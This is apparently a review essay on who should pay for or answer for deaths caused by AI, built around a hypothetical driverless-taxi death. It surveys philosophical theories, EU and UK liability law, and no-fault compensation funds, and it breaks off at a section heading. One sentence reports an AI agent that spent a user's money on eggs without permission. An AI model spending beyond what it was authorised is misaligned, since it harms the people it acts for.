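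### Whether a safer machine shows less care

Suppose driverless taxis kill a fifth as many pedestrians per kilometre as human drivers do. After a night shift, a nurse leaves her car at work and takes a driverless taxi because she is afraid of hurting someone. On Tilley's account, the company that sends the taxi has renounced care for everyone along the route. Yet the nurse chose the taxi out of concern for those people, and they are safer because she did.

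Tilley has a partial reply. Cars that are safer overall will still kill some people, and in her view tort law is about what one person owes another, not about the total number of deaths. She would let the company run the taxis as long as it pays for the injuries, and if they are as safe as it hopes, it will pay less often. But it can't answer Joan's family by pointing to the strangers it has saved, any more than a surgeon can answer an injured patient by listing her successful operations.

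This is a good argument for making the company pay, but it doesn't show that the company looked down on Joan. Kauppinen's test was whether attributing an attitude to someone makes the best sense of what they do, and a company that replaces dangerous drivers with a safer machine may well be showing concern for pedestrians. The comparison with dynamite is also unfair, because the taxi routinely brakes for people. Tilley argues that software only approximates human understanding and will always struggle with unexpected events. If this prediction about technology proves wrong, she would have to say that pedestrians have a claim to human attention even when it protects them less well. Some people may feel that way, but most would presumably prefer the better protection.

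Tilley also accepts that once a community embraces a technology, using it no longer wrongs anyone. Existing law similarly exempts a dangerous activity from strict liability if it is common. Joan's death might then be a wrong if it happened in the first years of driverless taxis, but not if it happened once they were everywhere. Tilley warns against treating the spread of AI as consent, because pedestrians cannot choose to use only crosswalks that driverless cars avoid. But she does not propose a way for courts to distinguish acceptance from resignation.

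Gregory Keating, a legal scholar, has a less demanding theory, which Tilley finds too vague. He thinks careful conduct can be a "conditional" wrong if it would be unjust to leave the victim with the loss. The taxi case seems to fit, because the company earned the fare while Joan got nothing from the trip. The company would then wrong her family only if it left them to bear the loss. This avoids the claim that safe machines are insulting, but it weakens the case for a lawsuit, because a fund that charged the operators of driverless taxis might prevent the same injustice without naming any of them.

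### Answering for an accident

A careful company may owe a victim more than money. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can owe the victim an answer for harm that was not their fault. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm they caused if they had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did everything the obligation required.

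Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Like every driver, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the parents may ask him to account for what happened. He might only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from the driver even if they already know it. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, the driver can clear himself by showing that he took care, but he can't refuse to answer.

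Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something does not vanish when we fail to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver who failed to keep the child safe should do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect and hurt the parents a second time. By answering for the death, he acknowledges that they have a claim on him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we judge such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement.

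When AI does the harm, many people may meet Kiener's condition. He imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds the car up. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both contributed, and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same goes for testers, interface designers and safety consultants who played a part. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, but other people's involvement does not excuse anyone. Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible for what learning machines do, whereas Matthias feared that nobody would be.

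Joan's family could not question everyone who had worked on the taxi, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out one engineer. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer to them. He and the philosopher David Enoch had argued earlier that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, and Kiener had applied this to autonomous weapons. Critics replied that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that it need not, because the volunteer was answerable all along. By coming forward, the volunteer gives the family permission to turn to him in particular, so it is no longer unfair to pick him out.

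This depends on the right person volunteering. A company that could choose its representative might send a press officer, and one that feared a negligence suit might send nobody. To avoid this, the law could specify in advance who must answer.

Kiener doubts that people would still need blame if such a system worked, but he accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal fault. His approach could therefore help Joan's family find out whether the company had overlooked mirrors or had known about the danger and put off the repair, though they would need some way to check what the company told them.

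### Anger and its withdrawal

An explanation may also help victims to understand their own reactions. Rebera, in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), considers how people make sense of harm by AI when nobody can justifiably be held responsible. Reactive attitudes are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that we have in response to how others treat us. Rebera argues that people make sense of an injury partly by sustaining or withdrawing these feelings as they learn more about whoever caused it. Suppose a man knocks a woman over on a station platform, and she is angry. She makes sense of what happened by letting the anger go if she learns that he was having a seizure, or by staying angry if she learns that he did it for a bet.

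AI can disrupt this process. Joan's sister might be furious with the taxi, remember that it is a car, turn her anger on the company and then hear that the company was careful. She doesn't know what to do with her anger, though she has neither forgiven anyone nor discovered an excuse. Rebera calls the resulting injury hermeneutic harm, a harm to the victim's ability to make sense of what happened, and says it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Even if Königs is right that some person was at fault, the family may never learn who.

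Strict liability does not solve this problem and might make it worse. The claim does not depend on how careful the company was, so the court need not hear evidence about that, and the family could win without learning whether they had reason to be angry. Kiener's answerability would serve them better. But Rebera's argument is philosophical, and only research with bereaved families could show how common this harm is and whether an explanation relieves it.

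### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people can lose something when AI makes a grave decision about them, even if the decision is correct. Someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused insurance coverage for a treatment that would save her, deserves a decision from a human being who appreciates what it means for her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are human moral agents. An AI system might predict exactly what a good judge would decide, but it cannot take responsibility for imposing the sentence on the defendant.

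It is also not enough for someone to read out or sign off on the machine's conclusion. Susienka expects that few supervisors would overrule it. She quotes a warning from a Council of Europe report that they may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for systems they only partly control. The same could happen to Kiener's volunteer if the company gave him no say in how its taxis drove.

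Susienka writes mainly about judges, doctors and citizens. She treats autonomous vehicles separately because they often act too fast for a person to take over, and because she is concerned with duties that arise from existing relationships, such as a doctor's to a patient. Joan and the taxi company were strangers. Susienka's argument therefore doesn't show that the taxi's mistake wronged Joan.

It applies more naturally to what happens after the death. Whoever rules on the family's claim makes a decision about a particular person's life, and the people running a scheme with thousands of claims would be tempted to automate that decision. If a program approved the right sum within an hour, the family would have no sign that anyone had thought about Joan. A fund could avoid this by having an official meet them and take responsibility for the decision. On Susienka's account, then, victims can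 receive some of the respect they are owed without there being a defendant. She allows that people who have suffered from biased officials might prefer a machine, and she wants the public to decide which decisions humans should continue to make.

### Whom the laws name

To do what Tilley or Kiener wants, a law has to identify someone who must pay or answer for the harm, and a successful claim has to establish more than the fact that an accident happened. Recent laws and proposals differ widely on both points.

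In the EU, the family would sue the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive is already in force, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A recital quoted in DataGuidance's legal news notice *EU* treats developers of AI systems like other manufacturers. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, adds that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

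Joan's family would have to prove that the taxi was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. They would not have to prove carelessness. The word "entitled" brings the finding close to a statement of right, since the court would be saying that people in the street may expect a car to notice someone carrying a mirror. But "defective" describes the car, so the court would not be saying that the company had treated Joan badly. The company might also escape liability, because the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Morgan thinks that the equivalent defence in British law could defeat many claims over machine learning, where a defect may come to light only after an accident.

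A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to establish. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. If a claim succeeded, the court would have found a particular party careless. In October 2026, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei talked to Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Later that month, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing liability rules back. A Green member remarked that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home. For now, a European family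 that wants a court to find the company careless must rely on national law.

The family would get compensation most easily under British law, but they would learn least from the judgment. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 2021, the insurer must pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, or the owner must pay if the vehicle is uninsured. The family need not prove a defect or carelessness. The judgment would be against an insurance company, which nobody thinks wronged Joan, and would establish only that the car was driving itself and caused her death.

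The insurer may then sue the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. Morgan sees some promise in this, because insurers have the money and expertise to take on large technology companies. But some insurers will have business ties with the manufacturers, and the available claims are so hard to win that he expects the insurer to bear the loss in most cases where the vehicle itself was the cause. Even a successful claim would be a dispute between two companies, and Joan's family need not be involved.

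A British court that holds a human driver liable still calls him negligent, often for a lapse that deserves little blame. Under strict liability, someone hit by an automated car can get compensation more easily, but is less likely to hear that anyone did wrong. Morgan objects to applying strict liability only to automated cars. He thinks tort law should not favour one technology over another if both are equally dangerous, and that the rule discourages people from using automated cars. He suggests considering strict liability for human drivers too. That would give all victims the same claim, but it would remove the distinction between driving and delegating on which Tilley's theory depends.

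The 2018 Act also reduces the payment if the victim was partly to blame. To decide by how much, the court apparently has to imagine that the taxi was a conventional car or a defective product and compare its failings with the victim's. A judge could then say how badly the taxi drove. But lawyers could also argue over whether Joan should have looked before she crossed, even though nobody had to ask how the company tested its software.

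The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that takes responsibility for how it drives. This resembles Kiener's solution, except that the company answers mainly to the regulator and not to the bereaved. The insurer still pays the victims. Morgan, writing while the Act was still a bill, explains that it replaces the minister's list of automated vehicles with an authorisation process. The safety principles for that process must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

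The boldest declaration is in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published in July 2026 for American state legislatures. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The bill would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and would declare developing, training and releasing such models "an abnormally dangerous activity", the legal category that covers blasting. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. The bill's findings attribute every catastrophe caused by an AI model to decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it, which amounts to denying by statute that there is a responsibility gap.

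The bill also has an answer to Kiener's problem of abundance. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that had contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Companies and users further down the line would be exempt. Elsewhere the bill uses the language of wrongdoing, calling it a "violation" to cause catastrophic harm, for which the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties even from a careful developer. But the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives mostly practical reasons. Victims can't prove what went on inside a laboratory, and strict liability gives developers an incentive to make their models safe before release.

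Joan's death would fall outside the bill. Software built only to drive a taxi would probably count as a single-task system, which the bill excludes. The bill also covers only catastrophic harms, which must involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure, though deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months count together. The bill leaves other claims intact, so the family of a single victim could still sue, but they would have to prove negligence or a product defect, which the bill does not require of families whose relatives died in a catastrophic harm.

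## The case for paying victims without asking who was at fault

Most of the laws described so far would require Joan Pell's family to prove something against somebody before receiving any money. Supporters of no-fault schemes object that injured and bereaved people need money and care soon, and need them just as much if the taxi company was careful as if it was careless. They argue that the state can pay first and investigate the company separately if it wants to.

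### Fault as a test for payment

A large part of what defendants spend on lawsuits never reaches the people they injured. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) cites American studies of car accident cases from the 1980s, in which legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent and injured people kept about 52 cents. A 1991 study estimated that a true no-fault system would lose only about seven cents of each dollar. These figures are old and concern human drivers. A dispute about driving software would probably cost more, since each side would need experts to reconstruct what the software did.

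Lawsuits are also slow. Pearl, in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, expects courts to take decades to adapt the law to autonomous vehicles and to reach some nonsensical verdicts along the way. The first victims would bear that uncertainty. By contrast, the fund for victims of the 2007 Minnesota bridge collapse promised to decide and pay every claim within 120 days.

A family can also lose because of what the victim did. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a plaintiff who was even one percent at fault recovers nothing. In 33 other states, she recovers nothing once her share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. If Joan's mirror blocked her view of the taxi, the company's lawyers would have good reason to argue that she was partly at fault.

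Fault-based liability can also be unfair to the person who pays, because equally careless people can face very different consequences. In his 1995 essay "Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss", the philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shop window on the same street. Nothing happens to Fortune, but the traffic ahead of Fate slows down and he hits a motorcyclist named Hurt. Hurt will never walk again and sues Fate for $5 million, enough to ruin him.

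This is a strong objection to making an ordinary driver pay out of his own pocket, though in practice his insurer usually pays. It is weaker against a taxi company. A fleet that drives millions of kilometres will have roughly as many accidents as its safety record predicts, so over time its liability depends less on luck. The unfairness to victims remains, because Hurt would be just as disabled if a falling branch had hit him but would have nobody to sue.

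In papers from the 1970s, the legal philosopher Jules Coleman argued that justice requires someone to make good a wrongful loss, but not necessarily the person who caused it. Unlike a thief, a careless driver usually has no gain that he ought to give back, so an insurance fund can make good the victim's loss just as well as he can. Coleman later decided that this view left out the relationship between wrongdoer and victim. In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), he held that wrongdoers have a duty to repair the losses they cause, but he allowed that this duty might not arise where a community already deals with accident losses in some other way.

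Coleman's early argument covers only wrongful losses. If the company was careful and Joan's death wronged nobody, the case for paying her family needs another basis, such as solidarity with people in need or the idea that those who benefit from driverless taxis should share the cost of compensating the families of people they kill.

### What a prompt payment expresses

Supporters of no-fault schemes can also argue that these schemes show more respect for victims than lawsuits do. Suppose identical taxis kill two pedestrians, but only one family's lawyers find an email about a postponed repair. That family receives a large sum, while the other may receive nothing and may have to hear a judge say that nobody wronged the person they lost. A no-fault fund would pay both families because someone they loved had died. The royal commission behind New Zealand's accident scheme called this principle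 "community responsibility" in 1967.

A fund can also clearly express the equal worth of victims by paying the same amount for each death. Courts usually base part of an award on lost earnings, so a banker's death costs a defendant more than a cleaner's. Pearl describes the charitable fund set up after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, a university in the United States, which paid $180,000 to each of the 32 bereaved families.

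Few designers of AI schemes go that far. Abraham and Rabin would replace lost wages only up to $1 million, partly because without a limit low earners would pay, through the price of their cars, to insure the incomes of high earners. For a death, their fund would pay according to the heirs' ages and their relationship to the person who died, so the sum would reflect the survivors' loss rather than the worth of the life.

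Hershovitz would reply that a payment can show concern for a victim without recognising that she had a right to better treatment. Defenders of a fund can answer that Joan's family would receive the money as a legal right rather than as charity, and could appeal if an official refused it. But that right would be against the community, and a universal accident scheme would give the same right to someone hit by a falling branch. The payment therefore could not express the idea that anyone ought to have treated Joan differently.

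### How the AI schemes would work

Abraham and Rabin take workers' compensation as their precedent. More than a century ago, American employers became financially responsible for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in exchange workers lost the right to sue them over those injuries. Abraham and Rabin propose a similar exchange for vehicles that need no human ready to take over, starting once these make up a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States. Pearl's model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an American fund that pays for vaccine injuries out of a small tax on each dose.

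The other proposals cover more than vehicles. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose "AI guarantee schemes", similar to the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, deals with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products with official supervision and temporary exemptions from some rules. Haykel's "net" is for harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as shopping, with little supervision.

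| Proposal | Who pays | Who may claim | What the claimant must show | Whether the right to sue survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Rabin | Vehicle manufacturers | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders | A bodily injury that arose from the vehicle's operation | Mostly not, but claims for punitive damages and claims against outside wrongdoers remain |
| Pearl | Buyers and sellers of the vehicles, through a sales tax | People injured in crashes of fully autonomous vehicles, and the estates of those killed | An injury or death from such a crash | Yes, for anyone who rejects the fund's offer |
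| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | The AI industry, at least in part | People harmed by AI who have little or no prospect of winning a lawsuit | That the harm was unforeseeable, or that a lawsuit would be too uncertain, costly or complex | Yes |
| Tran | The state | People harmed by AI tests in sandboxes | Harm from the test, without proof of fault or a defect | Left open |
| Haykel | AI companies, through contributions | People and firms harmed by AI agents | Harm of a kind that the scheme covers | No in the pure version, yes in the mixed ones |

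Under Abraham and Rabin's scheme, Joan's family would send their claim to the taxi's insurer, which would forward it to a federal fund. The fund could pay them up to $1 million. If Joan had survived, it would have covered her medical costs without limit, along with her lost wages and up to $500,000 for permanent injuries. If the fund refused the claim, an administrative judge would review the decision, using only the documents where possible.

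The fund would at first charge manufacturers according to their market share, and later according to how many people their vehicles injured and how badly. Manufacturers would pay even for accidents that no existing technology could prevent, which would give them a reason to invent better technology. This addresses Haykel's concern that companies may spend too little on safety if they know a collective fund will pay for the harm they do.

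Abraham and Rabin make a troubling exception for a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a vehicle. They would not pay her, because they think such an injury does not really arise from the vehicle's operation. They expect these cases to be rare, and Joan's probably would not be one of them. But an official might still have to ask whether she had caused her own death, and would have no reason to ask whether the company had. For a family worried about how others see her, that may be worse than a scheme in which officials ask neither question.

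Pearl's scheme looks affordable, even with her arithmetic corrected. She estimates that a tax of $270 per vehicle would fund it in 2040, when, according to one forecast, Americans will buy 7.4 million autonomous vehicles a year. She assumes these vehicles will prevent 94 percent of crashes, which would leave 2,100 of 35,000 fatal crashes a year, but she uses 1,050. Her figure for injuries is also half what it should be. Correcting both figures raises the tax to about $530, which is still a small part of the price of a car.

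Erdélyi and Erdélyi designed their fund for the kind of accident that worried Matthias, in which nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. A court would probably reject a negligence claim in such a case, and the fund would then pay. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would require companies to join, because otherwise the least reliable ones might be the most eager to do so. They leave open how much the fund should pay, but suggest that it should ideally cover only substantial losses.

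Tran argues that the state should pay because officials design and supervise the sandbox, which makes the state "a co-producer of legal risk". The firm may have followed every rule, and the exemptions that allowed the test may also have weakened the victim's legal claim. A longer paper, *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran 2025), calls the state "a co-responsible actor" that ought to share the liability.

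Haykel would start with small pilot schemes, such as one for AI agents that spend money without permission. One such agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in 2025. Losses like this don't put anyone's standing at risk, and a fund could deal with them by publishing a list of covered harms and a payment for each.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers harm that crosses borders, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot that a firm in Southeast Asia has built on an American company's model. In a country with weak courts, the right to sue may be of little use, but international no-fault programmes for Covid-19 vaccine injuries covered people even in conflict zones. Tran also discusses the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, which provides at least €700 million from private insurance, then €500 million from national funds and €300 million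 from the member states together. A global system for AI might combine similar layers of funding, but the paper "does not propose a specific institutional design", so it does not settle who could claim or what they would have to prove.

### What the proposals offer in place of a verdict

Abraham and Rabin judge a liability system by whether it promotes safety and compensates the injured, and vindication is not among their aims. But they would still let victims sue for punitive damages, where state law allowed it, if a manufacturer behaved outrageously. Their examples include Takata's defective airbags and General Motors' faulty ignition switches. Such a lawsuit could vindicate a family whose relative died because managers had put off a repair. Abraham and Rabin keep these lawsuits, however, because the cost of paying into the fund may be "an insufficient incentive for these parties to take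 optimal care", not because the family is owed an answer. The family would also need some reason to suspect the managers, and the fund would not investigate the managers' conduct.

A manufacturer may have to decide whether to program a car to protect its passengers even when that endangers pedestrians. Abraham and Rabin think the liability system need not address this choice, because the manufacturer will pay for any injuries that result. If people find the choice unacceptable, regulators can forbid it. But this argument from incentives misses that, until regulators act, a company could decide that pedestrians should bear more of the danger and treat the payments as a business expense. In *Jacque*, the Wisconsin court wanted to prevent companies from treating damages this way.

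Pearl addresses the objection more directly, conceding that compensation funds usually give victims no public forum for their grievances, "an issue that is often extremely important to victims". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some families turned down a compensation fund and sued because they wanted the airlines to explain how the hijackers had got through security. Pearl replies that lawsuits do not guarantee an explanation either, since almost all of these families settled.

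This is a fair point about courts, but a fund could also let victims speak. Pearl quotes the legal scholar Stephan Landsman, who notes that being heard can make people more satisfied even if they speak only after the decision. A fund could therefore pay Joan's family quickly and hold a hearing later. The procedure Pearl describes for victims consists of a written petition, supporting documents and an internal appeal.

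Her scheme does protect the power to call a wrongdoer to account, which Zipursky thinks is the point of tort law. Joan's family would have to file with the fund first, but they could turn down its offer and sue the company. A family with savings could afford to do this, but one that needed the money for rent would probably accept the offer and so give up its claim against the company. Manufacturers that joined the scheme would also have to share data with the road safety regulator, so the regulator might learn why the taxi failed even if the family never did.

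Erdélyi and Erdélyi list the vindication of rights among the secondary aims of tort law. They also admit that funds offer less transparency and publicity than lawsuits, "attributes that may be of core importance to victims". Their fund would leave existing claims in place, so victims could still seek a verdict in court. The problem is a change they propose to negligence law.

Some American courts use the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, to decide whether a defendant was careless. A defendant is careless if P × L > B, where P is the probability of an injury, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of preventing it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add U, the economic and social benefit of AI innovation, so that a company would be careless only if P × L > B + U. Suppose a test with mirrors would have cost $90 and prevented an expected loss of $100. A company that skipped the test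 would be careless under the ordinary formula. If a court set U at $20, B + U would be $110 and the company would not be careless.

Joan's family would then hear that the company had met its duty to her because other people benefit from driverless taxis. Tilley objected to this kind of answer. The family might not qualify for the fund either, because the fund is mainly for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and a company that had considered the test could have foreseen the danger.

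Haykel accepts the trade-off, writing that no-fault schemes "prioritize swift compensation over accountability". But the report recommends looking at mixed systems that keep some of both. Its examples include the no-fault car schemes that Hershovitz approved of, which still allow lawsuits over serious injuries, and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. This fund pays victims when those responsible cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from them. Under a similar fund for AI, Joan's family would receive their money soon and a public body would pursue the company. This would resemble Hampton's picture of the state acting on the victim's behalf, provided that the fund pursued the company for what it had done wrong and told the family what it found.

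Tran's two 2025 papers base state payments to victims on the state's own responsibility for the test. Unlike payments from the industry funds, these could come with an acknowledgement that officials had exposed the victim to a danger for the public's benefit. The acknowledgement would address how officials had treated her, even if the firm had done nothing wrong. But if the firm had been careless, the acknowledgement would be misleading, and taxpayers would have to pay for the firm's carelessness.

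Tran is more worried about this in the 2026 paper, noting that the no-fault structure of the nuclear conventions "implicitly precludes holding negligent parties accountable". Tran also warns that if governments back such schemes for AI, the public may cover the losses while private companies keep the profits. Tran treats accountability as one consideration to balance against efficiency and political feasibility, and does not say how much accountability victims are owed.

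### Damages paid to the state

The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell separates payment from the victim's claim more completely than any of these writers. His *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes a form of strict liability in which damages go to the state and victims bear their own losses.

Shavell's argument is about incentives. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each still ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Since neither faces the full cost, both will travel too much and demand too little safety from manufacturers. If each owner instead pays $25,000 to the state and bears his own loss, each faces the full $50,000. Shavell argues that the same result follows if manufacturers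 pay the state and pass on the cost through a charge per mile.

The model covers only collisions between two vehicles, so it does not describe Joan's death. If the rule were applied to her case, the company would have to pay because its taxi killed her, but her family would receive none of the money. They would have to rely on insurance or welfare, and Shavell acknowledges the objection that his rule would not compensate victims. A no-fault fund would pay the family, though it would not hold the company accountable. Shavell's rule would do little of what Hershovitz wants from damages, because it gives the family no role even though it charges the company.

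### Doubts about blame itself

The case for no-fault schemes would be stronger if blame were not worth keeping. In "From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?" (2013), the legal scholar Nicola Lacey and the philosopher Hanna Pickard draw on the treatment of people with personality disorders. Clinicians hold these patients responsible for violence and other harmful behaviour but try not to respond with hostility, because patients who feel rejected may get worse or leave treatment. Lacey and Pickard call the hostile response "affective blame" and distinguish it from the judgement that someone did wrong. They argue that criminal courts could also hold offenders to account, and even punish them, without affective blame.

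Lacey and Pickard's argument counts against rage at an engineer whose software failed, but not against finding out what happened to Joan, since the clinicians do not pretend that a patient's violence was nobody's doing. Their argument therefore supports a calm public inquiry more than a fund that makes no inquiry.

Steven Kraaijeveld attacks the desire for punishment more directly. In "Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)" (2020), he accepts Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone when a robot does harm, but denies that this desire justifies punishment. He uses a debunking argument, in which he tries to show that the causes of an intuition give people no reason to think it true. For instance, the desire for retribution might have spread because it helped our ancestors cooperate, whether or not anyone deserved to suffer. Kraaijeveld compares retributive intuitions about robots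 to implicit biases and thinks people should take responsibility for controlling these intuitions.

If he is right, a retribution gap is a reason to restrain the public rather than to find a culprit. The vindication argument is harder to debunk because it concerns what happens to the victim. If people do think less of someone whose death goes unanswered, she loses standing in their eyes, even if they are wrong to think so and the habit has an unflattering origin.

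Danaher's "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) defends some responsibility gaps in decisions where every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed. People can pretend that nothing was lost, hand the decision to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Handing it to a machine is less harmful than handing it to another person, because nobody else has to carry the burden. This works only if people then accept that no human being is to blame. Joan's death did not involve such a decision, because nobody had to choose between her life and someone else's.

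In "A Way Forward for Responsibility in the Age of AI" (2024), Dane Leigh Gogoshin asks what moral responsibility is good for and argues that machines that cannot be responsible do not threaten what we ought to care about. Many writers since Matthias have assumed that such machines threaten the practice of holding people responsible, along with whatever makes it valuable. If the main purpose of blame is to make people behave better, safety rules and levies tied to accident records might achieve much of this. Hampton and Hershovitz would answer that responses to wrongdoing also protect the victim's standing. Defenders of no-fault schemes would then have to show that people go on respecting victims without a finding of fault, or add something to the scheme that protects their standing.

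## Does punishing wrongdoers change how people regard their victims?

Whether people keep respecting a victim when no one establishes fault is partly a factual question. Hampton's theory implies that a conviction should raise a victim's standing and that a failure to punish should lower it. Older research in social psychology suggests that people look down on victims who get no help. If so, a payment to Joan Pell's family might protect her standing about as well as a verdict would. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas, mostly in studies of crimes and small acts of unfairness.

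### A rape, a theft and a slap

*Testing the Expressive Theory of Punishment* (Bilz, 2016) reports three experiments on Hampton's claim. *Status and Moral Education* (Kłusek, 2024) describes them. In the first, participants watched a film about a rape trial in two parts. After the first part, which showed the aftermath of the rape, Bilz asked them how people living in the area would rate the victim and the offenders on a list of traits, three of which ("admired", "valuable" and "respected") measured social standing. Participants then saw either a conviction or a plea bargain and answered the same questions again. The conviction raised the victim's standing and lowered the offenders', while the plea bargain did the opposite.

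Because Bilz asked about the victim's standing twice, she could tell whether the conviction had raised it, the plea bargain had lowered it, or both. Comparing only the two endings would not have shown this. Hampton's theory requires both changes, and Bilz found both.

The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which involved a theft of credit. This partly answers Dagger's worry that the theory fits ordinary property crimes poorly, because people apparently think even a fraud victim gains respect when a court punishes the offender.

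In the third experiment, participants imagined that a car with diplomatic plates ran into theirs, and that the driver yelled at them and slapped their phone into their eye. They then learned that an American or a foreign court had convicted or acquitted him. Bilz expected the court's nationality to matter because a group's decision to punish shows what that group thinks of the victim. In her example, an all-black jury's verdict may show that other black people respect a black victim, but it reveals little about what white people think of black people, which an all-white jury's verdict could show.

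The results fitted this reasoning. A conviction by either court raised the victim's standing, but only a conviction by the foreign court also raised the standing of the victim's group. Convictions also improved participants' self-esteem, entirely through the change in their social standing. If the finding about outsiders holds more widely, residents of a district where a company tests its taxis might gain more from a national court's judgment than from their neighbours' sympathy. But nationality is unusually prominent when a diplomat hits a foreigner, and most accidents don't set one group against another so clearly.

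### What people were rating, and against what

Bilz's viewers predicted what local residents would think of the rape victim, rather than reporting how much they themselves respected her. A viewer could be certain that a plea bargain changed nothing about the victim's worth and still expect, perhaps too pessimistically, that her neighbours would think less of her. The predictions are therefore weaker evidence that anyone's own regard for her fell, though they still matter to a victim because people may avoid someone they expect others to look down on.

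Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment?*, describe a study in which Bregant, Shaw and the psychologist Katherine Kinzler told children aged five to eight about a theft. The children liked the victim more if the thief was punished than if he got away with it. The study supports Bilz with a more direct measure of people's own feelings, although young children may simply like everyone better in a story that ends well.

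In Bilz's first experiment, the alternative to conviction was a plea bargain. A plea bargain normally leaves the offender with a conviction, often for a lesser offence, so the experiment compared a full response with a reduced one. The drop in the victim's standing recalls the Jacques' complaint about the sheriff's $30 fine, which seemed to put a low price on the wrong. The third experiment used an acquittal, which comes after a court has heard the accusation, and some people may take it to mean that the victim lied. A no-fault fund neither lets a known offender off lightly nor rejects anyone's story.

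The rapists, the thief and the diplomat also acted deliberately. If Hieronymi is right that accidents imply nothing about the people they injure, a verdict has less to correct after an accident and should affect the victim's standing less. The effect would then be unlikely in Joan's case, because the taxi that killed her had been carefully tested, but it might be more likely when a death followed a postponed repair. Bilz's experiments involved no accidents, so they can't settle this.

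People seem to connect punishment with the victim even when no human is at fault. In "Judging the Goring Ox", which National Affairs' *The dark side* summarises, Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado studied judgements about punishing animals that attack people. They chose animals because nobody expects executing one to deter others. The greater the loss participants saw in an attack, the more retributive their judgements were. This is evidence that regard for a victim affects the wish to punish, but it does not show that punishing the animal makes people think more of the victim.

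One explanation of why punishment might raise a victim's standing is that the community spends resources on catching and punishing the offender, according to a summary on Grantome of a National Science Foundation grant to Princeton University. If this spending is what raises her standing, paying her bereaved family from a fund should help too, because the community would also be spending resources on her behalf.

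### Punishment as a sign of harm

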